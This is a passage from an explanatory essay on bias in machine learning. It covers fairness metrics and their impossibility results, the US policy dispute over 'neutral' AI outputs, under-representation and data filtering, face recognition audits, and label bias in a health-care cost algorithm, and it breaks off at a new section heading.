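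*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) states that the two worldviews conflict only when the data show a gap between groups. Both worldviews can be false at once. For example, if group B's true rate is 40%, half of the 20-point gap in the records is real and half comes from biased ratings. Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unlikely to hold in practice, and add a family of intermediate worldviews with a parameter for how biased the records are.

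Yeom and Tschantz also connect the worldviews to the fairness measures. They define disparity amplification as a gap between a model's acceptance rates that is wider than the gap in the construct. If the employer's records are accurate, the model's acceptance rate for group A can be up to 20 points higher than for group B. If the groups are equal, any gap is too wide. If group B's true rate is 40%, the limit is 10 points. They conclude that people who agree that models should not amplify disparities can still choose different tests. Someone who believes the groups are equal has reason to demand statistical parity, while someone who trusts the records has reason to demand equalized odds.

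### One name for two assumptions

Later papers use "we're all equal" for two different conditions. Yeom and Tschantz use it to mean that the true label is independent of group, so every group has the same base rate. Favier and colleagues use it to mean that the label is independent of group once the features are known, written Y ⊥ A | X. Under this second condition, two candidates with the same experience have the same chance of a positive label whatever their race, but base rates may differ if the groups differ in experience.

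The same data can fit one condition but not the other. If label bias is the only distortion, Favier and colleagues' dataset of 63 men and 37 women fits equal chances for equally qualified people but not equal base rates. They also invented a dataset for which the reverse is true, with 90 men and 90 women, 30 of each at every degree level.

| Share with a positive label | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | All |
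|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| Women | 33% | 33% | 67% | 44% |

Label bias could have turned equal base rates into these figures. The original common rate could have been anything from 33% to 67%, so even if we guess the kind of fairness correctly, many distributions remain possible. But label bias could not have produced the table from a world in which men and women with the same degree had the same chance. In Favier and colleagues' model, a single straight-line formula would then relate women's rates to men's at every degree level. Since the rates match for bachelor's degrees and doctorates, they would also have to match for master's degrees, and they don't.

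Conditional statistical parity lies between these extremes. It requires equal rates only among people who share certain chosen features. An employer might accept a degree, but not a postcode, as an explanation for a difference between groups. Choosing the fair distribution then means deciding which features may legitimately explain a gap.

### Pictures, patients and exam grades

Suppose women hold 10 of every 100 chief-executive posts, and someone asks an image generator for 100 pictures of a chief executive. Ten women would match the real proportion, and 50 would give the sexes equal shares. A world without past discrimination would presumably produce some other number, but nobody knows what it is. Employment law does not set a figure, because it covers who gets the job, not who appears in a picture. The purpose of the pictures is a better guide. Ten women is right for an article about who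 runs companies today, while a school making a careers poster has good reason to want more. A generator that draws only two women is biased whether the standard is the real proportion or equal shares.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew historically false scenes. A US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), describes such a case without naming the company, in which a model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was wrong. Several distributions are defensible for "a doctor", but pictures of the Founding Fathers should match the historical record, not equal shares or a more just past. A fair distribution for an image generator therefore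 has to specify a mix of people for each kind of request, because any single mix will be wrong for some requests.

Equal shares can also do harm in medicine. Suppose a disease affects 20 of every 1,000 people in group A and 60 of every 1,000 in group B. A screening model that flags 40 of every 1,000 people in each group satisfies statistical parity, but for every 1,000 people in each group, it misses at least 20 sick people in group B and alarms at least 20 healthy people in group A. If group B is sicker because it lives beside polluting factories, the disease might be equally common in a just world. That is a reason to clean up the factories, but a doctor who used the just world's figures would leave patients untreated. The observed rates still need checking, because they leave out sick people who never see a doctor. Yeom and Tschantz similarly warn that requiring statistical parity between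 the sexes can make predictions about physical strength too inaccurate to use.

A gap in exam grades is harder to interpret, even if the examiners marked every paper correctly. According to Friedler and colleagues, its meaning depends on what a college wants to select for. A college that wants the highest achievers at the time of admission may accept grades as they are. One that wants innate potential has to decide whether grades reveal what applicants were like at birth. One that wants to offset differences in class background will assume that the groups are equal. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who holds that people should not lose out because of the circumstances of their birth but should be responsible for their own effort and choices. On that view, the dispute is about the age at which people become responsible for their results.

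The exam itself may also work differently for different groups. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, function differently for African American candidates, which makes the scores a doubtful measure of their ability. Even a college that cared only about present achievement would then have reason to distrust part of the gap.

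### Unequal base rates and the impossibility result

If groups have different base rates in the distribution used to evaluate a model, no imperfect model can satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness. For example, if two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, a model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups satisfies equalized odds.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
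|---|---|---|
| Positive people | 500 | 200 |
| Positive people accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Negative people accepted | 100 | 160 |
| All accepted | 500 | 320 |
| Accepted people who are positive | 80% | 50% |

A positive prediction is right 80% of the time in one group and 50% in the other. The model therefore violates predictive parity, which requires a prediction to be equally reliable in every group. Bayes' theorem shows why:

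odds that a positive prediction is right = (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate) × base-rate odds.

Equalized odds makes the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate the same for both groups, here 4. Multiplying this ratio by the base-rate odds, which are 1 in the first group and one quarter in the second, gives odds of 4 and 1. This means that 80% of the people accepted from the first group are positive, compared with 50% from the second. To raise the second group's figure to 80% without changing its true positive rate, the model would have to lower that group's false positive rate from 20% to 5%. Negative people in the first group would then be four times as likely to be accepted as negative people in the second.

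Chouldechova proved this conflict for yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. If a score is calibrated, its average among people who have the predicted outcome and its average among people who don't cannot both be equal across the two groups, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Developers therefore have to choose. Yeom and Tschantz prefer equalized odds because predictive parity does not limit how much a model can widen a gap between groups. For example, if the base rates are 50% in one group and 20% in the other, a model could accept 97% of the first group and 3% of the second. It would satisfy predictive parity if 51% of the people it accepts and 19% of those it rejects are positive in each group, even though the gap in acceptance rates is 94 points and the gap in base rates is only 30. Under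 equalized odds, the gap in acceptance rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, so it can never exceed 30 points. With a difference of 0.6, it is 18 points.

The choice of P also affects how serious the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity is. Someone who believes that the groups are equal will attribute the difference between the base rates of 50% and 20% to biased records. In the distribution that person considers fair, the base rates are the same, so a model can satisfy both criteria. Tests on the recorded data would still show a conflict, and the only reason to discount it is the assumption about P.

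### The US dispute over neutral outputs

The choice of distribution has become a political issue in the United States. According to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, President Biden's policy emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination, particularly in the government's own use of AI, and President Trump's view is the inverse. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that allows federal agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful and put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. They must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's description of DEI includes manipulating how models represent race or sex.

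This wording fits Gemini's popes and Vikings, but it doesn't settle the case of the chief executives. Calling a mix of people manipulated requires an unmanipulated mix to compare it with. The training pictures can serve as that comparison only if they match the population of chief executives, and a developer who corrects them to match has also changed how the model represents the sexes.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their procedures by March 11, 2026. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documentation and may ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.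 In March, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. MeriTalk reported that an early version copied the order's wording on neutrality and named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of dogma. EPIC (2026) and other civil-society groups called the principles ill-defined and asked the agency to remove them from a revised draft. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections to that draft.

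The clause that took effect on October 19 is milder. According to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. On October 20 it issued contract templates for enforcing the principles and told its buyers that compliance is mandatory, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

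The order advised the government to be hesitant about regulating private AI models. But in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, proposed a policy that would apply well beyond procurement. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, under the proposal, companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers may be breaking the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Companies that comply with a Colorado law against AI-driven discrimination in employment and other important decisions may be breaking it too. The FTC (2026) argues that the Colorado law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs to serve the state's ideological aims, and that federal rules override it where the two conflict. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws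 over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the original law by then.

Critics object to the FTC's reasoning and its role. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center denies that removing bias makes a system less accurate. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

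The dispute over accuracy is partly about which labels to count as correct, since a change that lowers accuracy on a prejudiced manager's ratings can raise it on fair labels. The FTC's argument is stronger for questions with a documented answer, such as what a medieval pope looked like, than for the employment decisions that Colorado wanted to regulate, where the records may be wrong. The consumer lawyers' position also has limits, because forcing a model to predict equal rates of a disease that is more common in one group makes it less accurate about who is ill.

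### Whether the definition only moves the moral question

A critic may conclude that defining bias as a gap from P achieves little, because it moves the argument from whether a model is fair to whether P is fair. Mathematics can't determine whether a college should reward achievement or potential.

Friedler and colleagues accept that beliefs about the world come from outside the mathematics. They aim to separate those beliefs from the methods that depend on them, so that people can see which belief a method needs. They find that virtually all proposed methods for fair algorithms make such an assumption without stating it. Ordinary training does the same. An employer who fits a model to the manager's ratings and uses its predictions has treated P_D as good enough, even if nobody at the firm has discussed it.

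Once an employer states its P, others can test the factual part of it. If the employer claims that half of group B is suitable, it can ask independent assessors to re-rate a random sample of the applicants whom the manager marked down. If the assessors confirm nearly all of the manager's ratings, the employer would have to give up the claim or defend it on moral grounds, for example by arguing that applicants should not be penalized for the schools they went to.

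## Who gets into the data: collection and filtering

Independent assessors can check the ratings of the people in an employer's files, but they cannot identify who is missing from the files alone. Who is missing depends on how the employer collected its records and which ones it later discarded. Either step can leave the data with too few people from a group, or with people who are unrepresentative of it.

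### Why a model can neglect a small group

Suppose that 96% of the training examples come from a majority and 4% from a minority, and that the model is wrong about 1% of the majority and 30% of the minority. The overall error rate is

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 30% = 2.2%.

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy sees a model that is right almost 98% of the time. Training also aims to reduce overall error, and fixing the minority's errors reduces it only slightly. Halving the minority's error rate to 15% would lower the overall error rate by only 0.6 points. If the same change raised the majority's error rate from 1% to 1.7%, the overall error rate would rise slightly, so training would not favor the change.

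Fitting the majority conflicts with fitting the minority only when the two groups need different rules. If the features predict the label in the same way in both groups, what the model learns from the majority also applies to the minority, and having few minority examples may do little harm. A group's share of the data therefore does not show whether the model will work badly for that group, or whether more data would help.

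### Three sources of a gap in errors

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + statistical bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best rule would make with the recorded features. Suppose half of each group scores high on an employer's test. In group A, 75% of high scorers and 25% of low scorers are suitable, while in group B the figures are 60% and 40%. The best rule accepts the high scorers in both groups, and it misjudges 25% of group A and 40% of group B. Data on more applicants would not lower these error rates, but another feature, such as a sample of each applicant's work, might.

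The other two parts depend on the typical prediction for each person, which is the average prediction of models of the same type trained on many different samples, or the most common prediction if the answer is yes or no. Statistical bias is the error caused by the difference between this typical prediction and the best one. It is large when the type of model cannot fit the group, as when a straight line follows the majority's data closely but misses a curve in the minority's. Variance measures how far the predictions of models trained on single samples scatter around the typical one. A flexible model trained on few examples tends to have high variance.

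| Part of the error | Why it may be larger in one group | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The features predict the label less well | New features |
| Statistical bias | The type of model fits the group less well | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The group has few examples, or very varied ones | More examples |

For squared error, the expected error is the sum of noise, statistical bias and variance. For yes-or-no predictions, this sum needs a correction, because where the typical prediction is wrong, deviating from it sometimes gives the right answer, so variance lowers the error. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, statistical bias and variance. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs, a model can have equal expected errors in both groups only by using new information or departing from the best possible predictions.

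To find out whether more data would help, a developer can train the model on increasingly large parts of the data and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues assume that these curves eventually follow the formula

error with *n* examples = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where α and β describe how fast the error falls and δ is what would remain with unlimited data. Take α = 2, β = ½ and δ = 10% for both groups. With 10,000 examples the majority has an error rate of 12%, and with 400 the minority has one of 20%. Collecting 10,000 examples from the minority would close the gap. If the minority's δ were 18%, the same effort would lower its error rate only from 28% to 20%. Even unlimited data on the minority could not bring the rate below 18%, which is six points above the majority's 12%.

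Chen and colleagues applied the method to three tasks. In one, a model used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men who did. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this gap by 40%, but the fitted curves suggested that a gap of four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data, along with a gap of eight points in false positives. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and only 16% of high-earning men, so the recorded features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories.

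For book reviews, the squared error was 0.36 when the book's author was a woman and 0.22 when the author was a man. The curves suggested that collecting more reviews of books by authors of the less represented sex could eliminate the gap.

The third task was to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from notes made in their first 48 hours there. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%, so a group's size was a poor guide to its error rate. Black patients had a much higher error rate than Hispanic patients, although about 10% to 11% of both groups died. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

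A developer can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and statistical bias are harder to measure because both depend on the best possible rule. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that this rule is usually unavailable, so experiments often cannot estimate noise or statistical bias directly. Chen and colleagues also leave biased labels out of their analysis.

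### Experiments that change the mix

The clearest evidence that a group's share of the data matters comes from experiments that change only that share. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this with chest X-rays in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions, and trained neural networks on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images showed women. Every training set had 48,568 images, and the male and female portions had the same number of cases of each disease, so neither the amount of data nor the frequency of disease could explain a difference in the results.

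They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and tested each model separately on men and women. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was also true. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUC was significantly lower than with equal numbers. A balanced training set worked about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex. The result for single-sex training sets also held for two other network designs and a second collection of 224,316 X-rays.

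This shows that the training mix can cause a gap between the sexes in X-ray diagnosis, but not that it causes every such gap. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested another explanation, that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed in women's images. They varied the share of women in the same two collections and found that imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps. They attribute most of the difference to features of the datasets rather than to physiology. A model trained on balanced images could therefore still work better for one sex.

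Ceccon and colleagues go further in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, arguing that researchers have overrated under-representation as a cause of unfairness. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data and left the test data unchanged. They compared this with the label bias experiment described earlier, in which they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They ran each version ten times on seven datasets, one of which they used twice. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points.

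| Prediction task and groups compared | Nobody removed | 80% removed | All removed | Nobody removed, 20% of positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Local crime rates, by race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credit risk, by age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
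| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two cases, income by sex and chest X-rays, and significantly narrowed it for income by marital status. Changing a fifth of the positive labels harmed the income model as much as removing every woman from its training data.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested the two faults together. When they changed a fifth of the positive labels, the gap was smaller in six of the eight cases if they left the group out altogether than if they included it. They conclude that adding members of a disadvantaged group without checking their labels can do more harm than good. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for their main result, because only the difference for marital status exceeded the variation between runs.

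The findings fit the earlier calculation for the 1,000 applicants, in which shrinking group B to 40 typical members left the odds of a positive label unchanged. In that case, a model can learn most of what it needs from the majority. The X-ray results are not really a contradiction. Both teams used the NIH collection and found that a model trained without women performed worse on women. Men's and women's chests look different in an X-ray, so images of men are an imperfect substitute for images of women.

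But the experiment covers only the mildest form of under-representation, because Ceccon and colleagues chose whom to remove at random. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, distinguish this from self-selection, in which low-scoring members of the disadvantaged group are more likely to be missing. Self-selection therefore misrepresents the group as well as shrinking it. In their experiments, how the bias entered the data significantly affected how well methods for correcting it worked. Ceccon and colleagues also treat the datasets' original labels as correct, so an unchanged gap means only that the model matched those labels as unequally as before. They urge developers not to use the results to excuse neglecting inclusion, and recommend keeping scarce, well-labelled data on minorities for testing.

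### What face recognition audits can show

Face recognition is the best-known example of a technology that works worse for some groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The test used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In two face datasets that researchers commonly used at the time, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin.

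Many people concluded that the companies had trained their programs on too few dark-skinned women. This is plausible, but Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products and could not see the training data. Even a developer with access to the pictures may not know who is in them. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that the people shown in image collections usually have not stated their race or sex, so researchers rely on annotators' guesses.

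Later tests have mostly examined a different task, finding a person in a database of faces. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms varied between demographic groups. The algorithms have improved a great deal since then. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) said that a search with a leading algorithm is certain to succeed if the person is in the database and the photographs are recent enough, unaltered and reasonably clear, but still listed demographics among the exceptions.

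The exceptions mainly concern false positives, in which the system matches a face to somebody else. For its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, NIST searched a database of 349,746 with photographs of 654,431 people, whom it sorted by sex and four regions of birth. Algorithms can differ greatly in how evenly they treat these groups. In one example, the false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

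Part of the difference comes from the database, because a search has more chances to match the wrong person when the database contains more people who resemble the one in the photograph. The database included 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, which could account for a ratio of about three, but not 200. Group size also cannot explain another of NIST's examples, in which the rate for West African women was 19 times that for Eastern European women, because the database had only 10,675 West African women.

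These tests do not identify the cause either, because developers submit their algorithms as black boxes and NIST measures what an algorithm does without learning how the developer trained it. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positive rates differ when an algorithm's similarity scores run higher for one group than for another, and that too few training images of a group can have this effect. It adds that people who look alike produce false positives even in perfect photographs. Missed matches depend strongly on picture quality, which suffers, for example, when a camera underexposes dark skin.

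The UK government commissioned a test that ruled out the make-up of the database as an explanation. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software used for these searches. The laboratory recruited 401 people and searched for them among about 180,000 images, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian men, Asian women, Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

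When the software listed the most similar faces, it put the right person at the top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Differences appeared when the laboratory set a threshold, a minimum similarity score below which the software reports no match. A high threshold reduces false positives but causes the software to miss more people.

| Group | Searches with a false positive (threshold 0.8) | Searches that found the right person (threshold 0.9) |
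|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

The software produced many false positives for Asian people but also found the right person most often for them, as expected if it gave them higher scores in general. Black women had the most false positives without a similar advantage in correct matches. Since the database was balanced, these gaps must come from the software, the photographs or the faces themselves. The laboratory did not examine the training data, so the test shows that the system is uneven but not that Cognitec trained it on an uneven set of faces. Establishing that would require retraining the software with a different mix of faces, as Larrazabal and colleagues did with X-rays.

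The laboratory also calculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.7. Black women would make up 37% of these matches if the police searched equally for all six groups, but 9% if the searches followed arrest figures. White men's share would rise from 4% to 29%. Whom the police search for can thus affect who falls under suspicion more than the software's bias does.

The Home Office's *Summary* (December 2025) stressed that trained staff check every match. It also announced that the government had bought a new algorithm that can run at settings without significant demographic differences. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had pushed to keep using a system known to be biased because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Human checks do not catch every error. In the United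 States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to false matches by March 2026.

### Web material compared with the census

Developers of language models and image generators take much of their training data from the web, which is not a representative sample of the population. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that the growth of images online makes gender bias considerably worse. A second study by Guilbeault's group, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), compared nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube with US census data. The census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, but in the images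 and videos, women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles. The gap was largest for jobs with high status and pay.

Age is a useful test case because the census provides the population's actual age distribution, which can be compared with the one on the web. The two differ. Many claims about stereotypes can't be checked this way, so a critic can always reply that the stereotype is true.

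Counting men and women would not have revealed this age gap, because a collection could show equal numbers of male and female executives and still misrepresent the women by making them 15 years younger. Models can pick up the same pattern from text. Guilbeault's group found the association between women and youth in nine language models. When they had ChatGPT write and assess résumés, it portrayed women as younger and less experienced, and it rated older men highest.

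### Filtering as a second selection

Raw web data contain spam, pornography and broken pages, so developers filter them before training. An employer does the same on a small scale when it deletes every application with a missing test score. If one group is more likely to lack a score, the deletion reduces that group's share of the data, even though the rule isn't based on group membership. The filter multiplies the ratio of the group to everyone else by the ratio of the fractions kept from each, just as losing suitable applicants multiplied the odds of a positive label.

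The simplest filters use a list of forbidden words. Google built C4, a large collection of English web text, from a 2019 crawl of the web by removing every page that contained a word on a public list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used a program to estimate the dialect of each page, and found that the list had excluded 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

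The filter keeps 58% of pages in African American English and 93.8% of pages in White-aligned English. If 4% of the pages were in African American English before filtering and the rest were in White-aligned English, the African American English share would fall to 2.5%.

The list was also unusually likely to remove pages that mention gay and lesbian people. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed pages for each word and judged 36% of those with "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" to be neither offensive nor sexual. In a larger sample of removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups of mainly sexual documents. The filter's errors depended on whom a page was about. The filter also changed how the remaining pages portray people, since pages in which gay people discuss sex or quote an insult are more likely to be missing than pages about topics such as marriage law.

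Other filters try to keep good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference material such as Wikipedia and books from ordinary web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the reference material. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to articles from US high-school newspapers. It was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthy, educated, urban area. The scores did not match other signs of quality, such as whether news was factual or whether a book had won a literary prize, so the pattern may not simply reflect better newspapers at better-funded schools. The filter measured how closely writing resembled reference texts that developers had chosen.

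Collections of captioned images are filtered in a similar way. A common method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches its image, and discards pairs with low scores. In *Who's in and Who's out?* (2024), Hong, Agnew and colleagues audited this method on CommonPool, a large public collection. The filter excluded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than other data. Some of these groups already had too few examples, so filtering made their underrepresentation worse, an effect Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. They inferred people's groups from images, words and websites, so the exact rates depend on how accurate those inferences were.

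Newer work suggests that the problem extends beyond a few badly designed filters. For *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers remove harmful text, and then tested the methods. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups that are vulnerable to discrimination rarer in the data. A filter that relies on words tends to remove both pages that attack a group and pages in which its members describe being attacked, because the two share much of their vocabulary.

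Leaving some harmful text in the training data may even help reduce toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained small language models with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The models produced more toxic text at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. After suppression, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic for the same general ability. The result is about toxicity rather than the representation of groups, and larger models may behave differently. Still, it weakens the argument that a filter's side effects are acceptable because the filter makes models safer.

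OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a filter's side effects in unusual detail. Before training the image generator, the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the data. It then noticed that models trained on the filtered data produced more men and fewer women. The filter had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. If the data had started with equal numbers of women and men, these rates would have lowered women's share from 50% to 47.8%. OpenAI offered two explanations, that the original data contained more sexualised pictures of women and that the filter was more likely to flag images of women.

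The company kept the filter and reweighted the remaining pictures. It trained a second classifier to tell whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. If *p* is the probability of "unfiltered" that this classifier assigns to a picture, the picture's weight in training is

*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

A type of picture that the filter often removed is more common in the unfiltered collection than in the filtered one, so *p* is above one half and each remaining example gets a weight above 1. In the simplified case with equal numbers, a picture of a woman gets a weight of 50 / 47.8, or 1.05, and a picture of a man gets 50 / 52.2, or 0.96, which restores the original balance. OpenAI reported that reweighting greatly reduced the filter's effect on the frequency of the two words.

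Reweighting can only affect pictures that the filter kept. If the filter had removed every photograph of a woman breastfeeding, giving more weight to other photographs of women would make up for the lower number of women but not for the missing scene.

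## What the labels record

If the employer collects and filters its data without error, its files cover all 1,000 applicants and describe their features correctly. The sample is then perfectly representative, but its labels are still unfair if the manager marks 80 suitable members of group B as unsuitable.

A label is a measurement that someone makes, as when an insurer adds up a patient's bills, a police officer makes an arrest, or a recruiter turns down a candidate. The developer then trains the model to predict the label, although it may differ from what the developer wants to know. The label may measure a different quantity, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's health. It may measure the right quantity less completely for one group than for another, as arrests do with crime. Or it may only record a past decision, which the model then learns to repeat.

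### Cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm of this kind with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

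The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

| Patients with the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
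| Average yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The two findings are consistent because hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients who are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

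To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year that the algorithm was meant to predict.

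Obermeyer and colleagues got a more realistic estimate from a second experiment, in which they trained new models on the same patients, again leaving out race, and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The new label made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The patients it placed in the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted cost.

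The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%.

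Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the study's conclusions misleading because health systems also use information other than cost to select patients. Doctors at the hospital in the study did help decide which patients enrolled, but 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black, close to the 17.7% among those the algorithm put forward automatically.

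Health systems still use cost labels. *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, a UCLA trial registration, covers a method that the university's health system introduced in December 2024. The programme's stated goal is to reduce the use of care. Cost may be a reasonable label for that purpose, but it is the wrong one for finding the sickest patients.

### Arrests instead of crimes

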